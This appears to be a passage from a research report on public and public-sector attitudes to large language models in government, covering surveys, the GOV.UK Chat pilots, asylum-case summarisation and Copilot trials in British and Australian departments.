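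Many people had no firm view. Up to a quarter answered 5 or "don't know" on any one item. The question was about how agencies *could* use AI in the future, and the introduction mentioned Alexa, Siri and online recommendations, so respondents might have been picturing very different uses, such as a chatbot or an automated tax inspection.

The low figure for privacy partly reflects the wording. In the same survey, 52% thought a public agency would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, 20 points more than the share confident that agencies using AI would protect it. The question about AI also covered unauthorised access, so people who trust an agency not to misuse their data could still lack confidence because they expect it to be hacked.

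A 2024 OECD survey asked about using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes. Forty percent of respondents thought this was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. These views were more favourable than the British figures on concern, perhaps because "help process" implies a smaller role for AI than "assess eligibility".

The UK government tracks public attitudes to data and AI through a repeated survey run for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). For the fourth wave, in July and August 2024, researchers surveyed 4,947 adults online and a smaller group of people with very low digital engagement by phone. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports that 43% of the online sample expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 33% expected a negative one. More than half thought public services already used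 AI at least sometimes.

In the tracker, 85% of respondents trusted the NHS to act in their best interest, but only 38% trusted the government to do so. People might therefore accept a chatbot from their hospital but distrust an identical one from the benefits office.

A more recent and much larger survey by DSIT (2026) analysed answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over at randomly selected addresses between November 2025 and March 2026. The most commonly chosen benefit of AI was easier access to information or advice (47%), which a government chatbot offers. The most common worries were inaccurate information (74%) and privacy and security (69%), which are both risks of a government chatbot.

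### What users think of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government matters. It draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK, the government's website, and links to the pages it used. It can't approve or refuse a claim.

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) distinguishes between AI tools that people choose to use and AI systems that affect them whether they like it or not. People usually feel in control of when and how they use a tool they have chosen. A user who dislikes GOV.UK Chat can go back to the website, but a claimant can't as easily opt out of software that assesses their eligibility for benefits.

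The Government Digital Service has tested its chatbot in stages since 2023. Officials from across government first tried to break the system, then a dozen users tested it, and then the team invited 1,000 people to a private pilot (Government Digital Service, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). In that pilot, 70% found the answers useful and 65% were satisfied (Government Transformation, *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*).

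Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version of the chatbot. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the GOV.UK phone app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied.

The figures of 73% and 64% appear to come from only 45 survey responses, since they match 33 and 29 out of 45. Even if the 45 people were a random sample of users, the margin of error would be 13 or 14 points. They had also agreed to test a government app and then answer questions about it, so they were probably keener than most.

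Satisfaction was no higher than in the 2023 pilot, although the chatbot's accuracy had risen from 76% in the Government Digital Service's earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest. There were so few responses that a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. People's expectations may also have risen, because by 2026 many were used to good commercial chatbots.

The 90% includes only answers that assessors judged to meet all the standards of GOV.UK's published content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers covered some parts of a question but not others. However, the chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79% of such questions (0.88 × 0.90) got a fully accurate answer. This is a good result for a difficult task, but someone who relies on an incomplete answer about childcare support could lose money.

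Users also wanted faster answers. The average wait was 10.7 seconds, and satisfaction rose when the team simulated quicker responses in a test with 144 people. More powerful models tended to be slower, and the team put accuracy ahead of speed. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot did not offer.

The government added the chatbot to its app in March 2026 and announced it in May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Tax, driving and benefits were the most popular subjects. In research sessions, people liked asking questions in plain English, getting a clear place to start, and having links to the original guidance.

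Those links matter because the chatbot warns people that it can be wrong. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three opening screens. The first explains the chatbot's purpose, the second warns that AI can make mistakes and asks users to check the sources, and the third explains what happens to their conversations. Pilot users expected such warnings and appreciated being able to check answers easily. Some also found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government.

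Pilot users' fairly positive views seem to conflict with the low confidence the OECD found in the UK. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons in 2026 said products and services that use AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries. One reason for the difference is that the pilot users had chosen to take part. Another is that people asked about AI in general think of many uses that worry them more than a chatbot that explains childcare rules. When Enock and Margetts asked specifically about information on public services, 71% of British adults trusted LLMs at least somewhat, which is close to the share of pilot users who found GOV.UK Chat useful.

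A fairer comparison may be with other online government services. In DSIT's large survey, 82% of people who had used one in the past year reported a positive experience. The chatbot's 64% is lower, but the questions were different, and renewing a driving licence online is simpler than working out what help a new parent can claim.

### Letters, consultations and asylum files

Governments use some LLMs that citizens never see. In France, the Services Publics+ platform uses AI to help with drafting and to analyse feedback, while public servants keep control of final decisions, according to the OECD. People's views of such uses are less well documented than their views of chatbots.

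In the experiments on doctors' messages, people were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they believed AI had written it. The drop in satisfaction might be smaller for a letter from the tax office, because few people expect warmth from it or think the writer knows them. But an official letter can demand money or set a deadline, so people may care more about who checked it.

Governments could also use LLMs to summarise the thousands of responses that a public consultation can attract. The OECD suggests that AI could help officials take in more of what people say and send participants updates on what happened next. This might reduce doubts about whether consultations have any influence, as only 32% of people in its survey thought a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in one. But someone who has spent an evening writing a response may feel ignored if she learns that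 only an LLM read it, even if its summary was fair.

An LLM can also influence decisions about individuals. In October 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation into two generative AI tools that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses when deciding asylum claims. One summarises a claimant's case and the other searches policy information. The investigation reports that the Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their cases, and that its experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

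Officials still decide these claims, and they may notice some mistakes that the experts never see. But a summary can change a decision by leaving out one important detail, such as a threat that the claimant mentioned only once. The difference between an LLM and eligibility software matters less here, because people's concerns about the software (staff relying on it too much, and nobody knowing who is responsible for a mistake) apply equally to the LLM.

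### The conditions people name

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked respondents what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, and let them choose several answers from a list. Respondents chose laws and regulation most often (72%, up from 62% in the first wave of the survey), followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information on how AI systems had made decisions about them (61%).

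Most people (63%) were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. The researchers then told respondents that AI systems are often meant to be faster and more accurate than people, but that it may not be possible to explain their decisions. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation. 62% thought decisions should always come with an explanation, including 37% who wanted humans to always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

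The Tony Blair Institute argues that the practical test of an AI system is whether it improves on the status quo, since human officials make mistakes too. On this view, people who insist on explanations might end up with more wrong decisions. But an explanation helps people spot and challenge a wrong decision. Suppose the benefits office refuses a claim from Ruth, the invented patient with high blood pressure, because its records show savings that belong to her sister. Even if the system is right 98% of the time, that doesn't help her. If the letter explains that her savings were too high, she can see the mistake and appeal.

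These conditions suit decisions better than they suit chatbots. If GOV.UK Chat wrongly told Ruth that she couldn't claim, she would have no decision to appeal against and might never apply. A link to the rules or a person to ask would help her. An LLM's explanation is also less useful than it looks, because the model can write a plausible reason for an answer without describing how it produced that answer.

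Most people (83%) were also concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI systems. GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude models through an Amazon platform. A public body can use a company's model without giving the company data for training, but users can't be expected to know this unless someone tells them.

Support for regulation is just as strong in newer data. In DSIT's survey, 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, and 78% that it was needed to make their development more transparent. Reducing bias and stopping AI from replacing jobs each had 71% support.

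### Would regulation make people more accepting?

The question asked only what would make people more comfortable, so the 72% doesn't show that a new law would win over most sceptics. Someone strongly opposed to AI in the benefits office might be slightly more comfortable with a law in place and still reject it. Also, since 63% of the public were uncomfortable with AI decisions, at least 9% must have chosen laws without having said they were uncomfortable.

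Respondents also chose their answers from a list, without having to say whether they would accept slower services or higher taxes in return for regulation. They probably imagined a good, well-enforced law, which many people doubt they would get. Across OECD countries, only 42% thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies appropriately.

People may want regulation because they are worried about AI. Demand for laws and concern about AI both rose between the two waves of the British survey, as we would expect if concern was driving the demand. If so, the 72% figure is partly a measure of worry.

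People can also be wrong about how they will react. Many told Healthwatch that knowing how their data is used would make them more comfortable with ambient scribes, but fewer New York patients agreed to the use of a scribe when the consent form explained this. A law might also make people less willing to accept AI if the debate about it drew attention to dangers they had never considered.

The OECD's regression analysis provides the strongest evidence in favour of regulation. It compared people who were alike in education, knowledge of AI and other traits. Those who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than those who did not. No other opinion about government made as much difference. The OECD suggests that good governance and confidence in AI could reinforce each other.

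However, people who expected their country to reduce greenhouse gas emissions were also confident in 0.39 more outcomes. Emissions have little to do with whether a benefits office uses AI fairly, so some of these links probably reflect a general faith in government. The analysis controlled for trust in the national government and civil service, but a single trust question can't measure all of that faith. The analysis also measured whether people expect good regulation, not whether they want more of it.

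Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but a year later more than 40% of people in each of four member states (Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and Slovakia) had low confidence in their government's use of AI. Many of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect, and few people probably knew about those that had.

An experiment gives better evidence than asking people what would reassure them. DSIT's tracker included a conjoint experiment, a kind of vignette experiment that varies several features of a scenario at once.

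DSIT's scenarios described organisations sharing data, and varied who was involved, what they would use the data for and which safeguards applied. Who was involved mattered most. People favoured scenarios with NHS services and disliked those with big technology companies. The safeguards had only slight effects:

| Safeguard | Anonymised data | Identifiable data |
|---|---|---|
| Public control over some permissions | Slightly positive | Slightly positive |
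| Full transparency about who has access | Slightly positive | None |
| Full transparency about how the data is used | None | None |
| Time limits on access | Slightly negative | None |
| Secure research environments | Slightly negative | None |

Oddly, time limits and secure environments made people slightly less willing to share anonymised data, even though both reduce the risk. Perhaps mentioning a precaution reminded people of the risk. The experiment was about data sharing rather than AI, and the safeguards did not include a new law or a right of appeal, so it doesn't show what effect either would have. But it suggests that a government with low public trust can't rely on safeguards alone to make people comfortable.

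A real service would provide a better test. A benefits office could let every claimant choose between a faster decision with AI assistance and a slower one without it, and promise a random half that an official would review any AI-assisted decision on request. If many more people in that half chose AI, the right to a review would be affecting people's choices as well as their stated views.

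## What do public employees think of using LLMs?

The officials who would review AI-assisted decisions already use LLMs, mainly for emails, documents and meeting notes. Most users say this saves them time, and those in the largest British trial estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. But many of the people who tried the software had volunteered, and one department in that trial found no evidence that saving time had made its staff more productive.

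### An early British survey

*Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 938 British public service workers in November 2023. The respondents, recruited through Prolific, worked in the NHS, schools, universities, social care or the emergency services, so the sample left out most civil servants and council office staff. Of the respondents, 45% were aware of generative AI in their area of work and 22% used it themselves. Use was highest in universities (36%) and lowest in social care (11%).

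Some of the headline results describe only people who used generative AI. Bright and colleagues report that 61% trusted its outputs, but they asked only the 209 users. Those who said they trusted it therefore made up about 14% of the whole sample, and the survey doesn't show whether non-users trusted it. Among these users, 32% said their workplace had clear guidance, and 53% understood who was accountable for what the AI produced.

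NHS staff said they spent almost half their time on bureaucracy. Those who believed AI could reduce this paperwork guessed that it could bring the share below 30% in the future, which would save a day a week.

### How many use LLMs now?

An overlapping team later ran a larger survey, reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025 they surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries, again through Prolific. In the UK, 55% said they had used generative AI at work.

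The reported rise in generative AI use, from 22% in 2023 to 55%, probably overstates the true increase. The 55% appears to include people who had tried generative AI and stopped, while the 22% covered only current users. Across all the countries, about 15% of people who had used any kind of AI at work no longer did. If the same proportion of British users had given up generative AI, about 47% of British respondents were still using it. The later survey also covered more professions, including technology staff, who use AI the most.

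Esnaashari and colleagues found that 70% of their US respondents had used generative AI, but a Gallup survey with a better sample gives a much lower figure. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports that 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28% in spring 2024. Only 21% used it at least a few times a week. Gallup used a probability sample, whereas Esnaashari and colleagues used an opt-in sample from Prolific. Gallup's figure excludes people who had tried AI only once or twice, which would tend to lower it, but it covers every kind of AI and was collected several months later, which would tend to raise it. The difference in samples therefore probably explains much of the gap.

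There is less evidence on local government staff and social workers. Nearly half of the British respondents in the March 2025 survey worked in local government, but the paper doesn't give their answers separately. Of the 188 respondents in social welfare and housing across all the countries, 49% had used generative AI, the lowest share of any profession. Meeting minutes were a common use among them, perhaps because social workers have many case meetings to write up.

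In every profession, staff were least likely to use generative AI for work directly with the public. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read or edit documents.

### The Copilot trials

The British and Australian governments have both tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an LLM assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can search an organisation's files as well as write and summarise text.

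In the largest trial, 12 British government organisations gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff between October and December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the answers of the 7,115 who completed a survey. Two of the organisations published their own evaluations. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and runs Jobcentres, continued its trial until March 2025 and surveyed both users and staff without licences (DWP, 2026). The Department for Business and Trade asked staff to keep a week's diary of the tasks they did with Copilot (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025).

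The Australian Treasury ran a smaller trial with 218 volunteers over 14 weeks in 2024. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) includes surveys from before and after the trial.

| Evaluation | Who answered | Opinion of Copilot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 users | 82% would not want to go back to working without it | 26 minutes a day, by users' own estimates |
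| DWP | 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 95% of users very or somewhat satisfied | 19 minutes a day, from comparing the two groups |
| Department for Business and Trade | 300 licence holders | 72% satisfied, under 1% dissatisfied | From 1.3 hours saved per draft to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |
| Australian Treasury | 136 users after the trial | 21% negative afterwards, none before | Not measured |

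Employees used LLMs mainly for meetings and messages. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, 16% of the 1,424 recorded tasks were transcribing or summarising a meeting, 12% were writing an email and 11% were summarising emails and other messages. In the cross-government trial, up to 71% of licence holders used Copilot in Teams, where they hold online meetings, but no more than 24% used it in PowerPoint or Excel.

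Some staff valued Copilot for reasons other than speed. Neurodivergent staff at the Department for Business and Trade were more likely than others to recommend it, and a user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". Another user with ADHD, at the Department for Work and Pensions, found that Copilot made it easier to focus in meetings where many people were talking.

### Minutes saved and work done

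The Government Digital Service based its estimate of 26 minutes saved a day on users' choices from a list of ranges, such as "none or less than 5 minutes", taking the midpoint of each. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving. The estimates seem high compared with usage data from the Department for Business and Trade, where licence holders averaged only 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or about 1.1 a day. If staff elsewhere used it as little, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to produce the estimated daily saving.

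DWP tried to improve on such estimates by comparing Copilot users with non-users. It asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for job, age, interest in AI and other differences, it estimated that users saved between 9 and 26 minutes a day on each task. The headline figure of 19 minutes is the average saving per task, not the total per day. The eight savings add up to 155 minutes a day, but only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day, so some of the difference between the groups probably has nothing to do with Copilot.

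The Department for Business and Trade subtracted time from its estimates of time saved when Copilot's output went unused, or when someone did a task only because they had Copilot. Generating an image seemed to save 1.5 hours before these adjustments, but to add half an hour after them. The adjustments may be too large in some cases, since an official can still benefit from a summary of a report they would otherwise never have read. Even so, they show how a tool can speed up each task while increasing the number of tasks.

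The department also watched 11 people do set exercises, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised two reports in about 13 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes for the others, and did it more accurately. But they took longer to analyse data in Excel and did it worse. They made slides faster but less accurately, scoring 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy compared with 5 for the others. Each group had only two or three people, so one skilled or careless person could have produced any of these results.

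The department found no evidence that time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement either. This finding is weak because productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it. The Australian Treasury also found no clear evidence of better work during its short trial.

Saving time may not increase output. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used the time they saved for training or a lunchtime walk, though 89% of Department for Work and Pensions users who saved time put it into other work. Even a small gain may cover a department's costs. The Australian Treasury calculated that a licence would pay for itself if a mid-level official moved 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work.

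All these trials used versions of Copilot from 2024 or early 2025. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so the results for spreadsheets and slides in particular may be out of date.

### Why volunteers give a rosier picture

People who volunteer to test an AI assistant tend to like AI already. DWP gave Copilot licences to staff who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, and these users were much more likely than non-users to have experience with AI and to have been interested in Copilot from the start. In the Australian Treasury's trial, 79% of those surveyed beforehand had at least a little experience of generative AI in their personal lives. Such people may learn to use an assistant sooner and be more forgiving when it fails.

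People who stop using the tool are less likely to answer a survey about it. Only 2% of respondents in the cross-government trial had never used Copilot, but in any 30-day period about 20% of licence holders didn't use it. Just over a third of licence holders responded. If the rest saved half as much time as the respondents, the average saving across all licence holders would be about 18 minutes, not the 26 that respondents reported. The average could be lower still if a department bought licences for its whole workforce, because some of those staff would never have wanted one.

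Users who hope to keep the software also have a reason to rate it generously. DWP acknowledges this risk, and 77% of its users were extremely interested in having their licence extended.

Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for enthusiasm. DWP found that Copilot users' job satisfaction was 0.70 points higher than non-users' on a seven-point scale, or 0.56 points after adjusting for interest in AI and other differences. We would expect this drop if keen people had inflated the result. But adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimated time saving from 11 minutes to 19. DWP suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks when they don't have Copilot. DWP also asked people to recall their initial interest after months of using Copilot, so their answers may partly reflect how well the trial had gone. And because it took no measurements before the trial, it can't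 rule out that users were already happier in their jobs.

The Department for Business and Trade could check for this bias better because it gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff. These staff were as satisfied as the volunteers, which seems to suggest that volunteering made little difference. However, only about 54 of them (roughly 18%) returned a usable diary, compared with about 35% of the volunteers, so those who did may have been the most interested.

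Volunteers are sometimes disappointed by the tools they try. In the Australian Treasury's trial of Copilot, 100 staff completed surveys both before and after. None of them felt negative about using it at the start, but 21% did by the end. Many had expected it to help with much of their work, but 59% of those surveyed afterwards said it had helped with a quarter or less. DWP, by contrast, reported that interest rose during its trial. This may be because its software was several months newer, or because its users described their earlier interest from memory, while the Treasury had asked beforehand.

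### What worries officials

In the March 2025 survey, 45% of generative AI users worried about accuracy. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of licence holders had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, 43% had not, and most of the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Some false information probably went unnoticed, as with health advice from chatbots. Staff in legal and policy roles found Copilot less useful than other staff did, and one said that in legal text "it's important that every word is right".

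Errors can also get into official records. In the DWP trial, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good, and one said they "barely have to update the notes". But some Australian Treasury staff found that Copilot attributed statements in documents to the wrong people. If this happens in meeting minutes, a later inquiry could blame an official for someone else's advice. The evaluations contain little about record keeping, although meeting notes were among the most common uses.

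More than 70% of both users and non-users told Esnaashari and colleagues that they were concerned about security and privacy. At the Department for Business and Trade, non-users wanted to know the basics, with one asking "what you put in, where does it go?" Users there generally trusted the department to manage security risks, but some confused the licensed Copilot with a free version, which had different rules. A few were so unsure of the rules that they used Copilot less than they could have.

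Some public employees worry about being accountable for work they produce with LLMs. One DWP user was reluctant to trust Copilot with anything they would have to defend to people outside the team. Australian Treasury staff wanted to be open about using Copilot, but didn't know when to tell their managers or how to credit it. They feared that using AI without saying so could damage public trust. In the Department for Business and Trade's exercises, some staff added the department's standard disclaimer to their work, but nobody mentioned the disclaimer in interviews.

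More than half of the respondents in the March 2025 survey, and 65% of those in the UK, said there was too little guidance. The UK government had published a framework for generative AI 14 months earlier, but only 8% of British respondents had heard of it. Some respondents were probably claiming to recognise a document they had never seen, since 9% of Americans also said they had heard of it.

Many staff find their own AI tools when their employer doesn't provide one. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. So at least 46% had used it even though, as far as they knew, their organisation had not adopted any. They did not necessarily break a rule, but many were probably putting work into consumer products that their employer had never checked. Supplying an approved tool may not stop this if staff think it is worse.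 The Australian Treasury had restricted Copilot's internet access for security reasons, and several of its staff preferred ChatGPT.

Fewer people worry about losing their jobs. In 2023, 16% of Bright and colleagues' respondents feared that AI would eventually replace their job, and users and non-users did not differ significantly. By March 2025, 16% of AI users and 23% of non-users were concerned about job security. Using AI may reassure people that it can't do their whole job, or people who feel threatened by AI may avoid it. Models have improved greatly since then, so more people may be worried now.

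### Managers and front-line staff

In the March 2025 survey, more supervisors (77%) than other staff (62%) had used generative AI. Among users, 85% of supervisors and 75% of others said it made them more productive. Much of a supervisor's work is drafting, summarising and reporting, which LLMs do well.

Managers may see less benefit in their staff's work than the staff do. In the Australian Treasury's trial, 63% of participants said Copilot had improved their work processes, but only 41% of the 49 managers surveyed saw an improvement in their team's. The other managers saw no effect. One possible reason is that a finished briefing may look the same to a manager however long the first draft took.

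Seniority also affects which benefits people notice. According to the Government Digital Service, the most senior British officials benefited most from Copilot's help with collaborating in Teams, while most other grades saved the most time on drafting. Junior staff were more likely than senior staff to say it improved their motivation, fulfilment or work-life balance. In a wider Australian trial, junior staff, lower management and technology specialists saw the largest gains in summarising, drafting and searching, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Overarching findings*.

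There is less evidence on staff who deal with the public. DWP gave no Copilot licences to front-line staff such as those in Jobcentres, so its results don't show how Copilot would affect an interview with a claimant. The cross-government trial did include caseworkers and other operational staff, who were among the most satisfied users. In the March 2025 survey, 71% of front-line workers had used generative AI, compared with 64% of others, but the difference was not significant. South Africans were more likely than others to work on the front line and to use AI, which may explain much of the difference. Front-line workers were less aware of official guidelines, although their mistakes are the most likely to affect a citizen directly.

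A manager's attitude can affect whether staff use AI. Makridis reports that in American public organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers strongly supported its use were frequent users, compared with 37% of those whose managers gave little support. Managers may also be more supportive where AI suits the work.

Employees may worry that managers will respond to time savings by demanding more. Just over half of South African users in the March 2025 survey said generative AI had increased what was expected of them, but fewer than 20% said so in the UK, the US or the EU countries. South Africa also had the most organisations that had formally adopted AI, so expectations elsewhere could rise as more employers adopt it.

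## Who is more accepting, and does use change minds?

Patients, students, teachers, officials and members of the general public who use LLMs tend to think better of them than those who don't. Men and people with higher incomes are also more positive than average. But using LLMs doesn't necessarily make people more positive about them. The share of Americans who use chatbots grew by about half between 2024 and 2026, yet overall concern about AI didn't fall, and it rose sharply among adults under 30, who use chatbots the most.

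### Weekly users and everyone else in the UK

In the Oxford Internet Institute's survey of 2,002 UK adults, which was about chatbots rather than AI in general, 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% worried about the risks. Enock and Margetts also had respondents place themselves on a scale from 0 (LLMs will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The average was 56.7, which is slightly favourable, but opinions varied widely.

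Respondents then rated how far they trusted six sources of information. Each person did this for two topics out of six, chosen at random, so roughly 670 people answered on each topic. These are the shares who trusted each source at least somewhat:

| Source | On health | On public services |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts | 97% | 88% |
| Online search | 82% | 90% |
| Friends and family | 80% | 87% |
| LLMs | 67% | 71% |
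| Newspapers and television | 42% | 57% |
| Social media | 19% | 32% |

Only 18% of people said they trusted LLMs "very much" for health, and 23.5% said so for public services. The gap between LLMs and online search may partly reflect what people call each one, since 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

To find out who was more positive, Enock and Margetts used a regression, which estimates the difference each trait makes among people who are alike in the other traits:

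| Trait | Difference on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---:|
| Uses LLMs at least weekly | +18.9 |
| Is male | +7.4 |
| Is ten years older | +1.7 |
| Is ten points further right on a 100-point political scale | +1.1 |
| Has a degree | +0.2 (not significant) |

The difference for weekly use has a margin of error of about 2.4 points and is more than twice the difference between men and women. Weekly users' odds of trusting LLMs were also 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents, depending on the topic. The shares of each group who trust LLMs differ by a smaller factor. For example, if half of the other respondents trust LLMs on a topic, their odds are 1 to 1, and odds four times as high (4 to 1) mean that 80% of weekly users trust them.

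Most weekly users were still worried, although their odds of being worried were 0.35 times those of other respondents. About 68% of the sample used LLMs weekly and 70% of the whole sample was worried. Together, these figures imply that roughly 63% of weekly users were worried, compared with 83% of the rest.

The survey may exaggerate the gap between users and other people. Its respondents had all joined an online panel, and 93% had used an LLM at least once. About three-quarters of those who didn't use one weekly had tried one, and some of them were presumably unimpressed. In the wider population, a larger share of the people who don't use LLMs regularly have never tried one, and they may have milder views.

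### Income, ethnicity, gender and age

American figures on these differences come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*. It asked whether people used chatbots and what effect they expected AI to have on them personally over the next 20 years:

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
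|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All adults | 49% | 23% | 31% |
| Men | 50% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 17% | 33% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 20% | 37% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 26% | 30% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 24% | 28% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 17% | 28% |
| Lower income | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| Middle income | 49% | 22% | 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 34% | 24% |
| White | 46% | 21% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 23% | 26% |
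| Black | 49% | 20% | 26% |
| Asian | 70% | 41% | 20% |

Income groups that use chatbots more are also more optimistic about AI. Upper-income people may be more hopeful because they find chatbots useful at work, or because they could cope better if AI took their job. Asian Americans use chatbots the most and were the only ethnic group in which more people expected AI to help than harm them. This remained true after Gottfried and colleagues accounted for gender, age, income and education, although the only Asian adults surveyed were English speakers.

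Gender doesn't fit this pattern. American women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to use chatbots in 2024 and have since caught up, yet about twice as many women expect AI to harm them as expect it to help them, while men are evenly divided. Men use chatbots more often (27% daily, against 20% of women), but in the UK survey they were more positive even after accounting for weekly use. Enock and Margetts suggest that women are more cautious because they suffer more of the harm people do with technology. The survey didn't cover which risks people had in mind, so this is only a plausible guess.

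The effect of age depends on the question. Americans under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm them, but those aged 65 and over were not very enthusiastic, and 29% of them were unsure. In the UK, a 70-year-old scored nearly seven points higher on average than a 30-year-old of the same gender, education and politics who used LLMs about as often. However, older people who join an online survey panel are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age.

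Ethnic differences in attitudes also vary between Britain and the United States. In the British survey that covered cancer scans and welfare claims, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025, *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*). Black Americans were less likely than White Americans to expect AI to harm them. Black respondents in the two countries may not disagree, because the British question was about a police technology that researchers have shown to be biased against ethnic minorities, while the American one was about AI in general.

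Attitudes vary with income in a similar way across the countries. In the UK, people with low incomes were more concerned than richer people about all eight uses of AI in that survey. Attitudes there also varied with digital skills. The closest American measure to digital skills is how much people have heard about AI. Of those who had heard a lot, 29% expected it to benefit them, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. But the two groups were almost equally likely to expect it to harm society (39% and 41%), so familiarity seems to be linked more to optimism about personal benefit than to optimism about society.

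Left and right differ more over some uses of AI than others. On the British survey's measure of benefit minus concern, which runs from −3 to +3, the average for assessing welfare eligibility was +0.2 among right-wing respondents and −0.6 among left-wing ones. For LLMs, the averages were almost the same (+0.4 and +0.3). In the US, Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to use chatbots, but Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence rose 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, so many people were probably judging the government rather than AI.

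### Concern rose before most people used chatbots

Pew Research Center found in August 2024 that 33% of US adults had ever used a chatbot, and in February 2026 that 49% used one. The question changed from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", which should exclude people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the real growth may be larger than 16 points.

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

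| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023. In July 2023 only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, so most of the newly concerned can't have been reacting to their own experience of it. News about AI is a likelier cause. Since 2023, use has grown quickly while overall concern has stayed level.

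Although the overall figure is level, concern has risen 16 points since 2024 among adults under 30 and fallen nine points among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults' ChatGPT use hardly changed in the year to February 2026, so reluctant new users probably don't explain why concern in this age group kept rising.

Worry about jobs is a better explanation. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 62% to 75%, in a single year. The share of young adults who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly also fell from 30% to 20%.

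Gallup's figures for all adults look different from Pew Research Center's. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The two organisations asked different questions. Of Gallup's respondents, 52% thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and people with that view can still be more concerned than excited. Both organisations found a steep rise in negative views among the young. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

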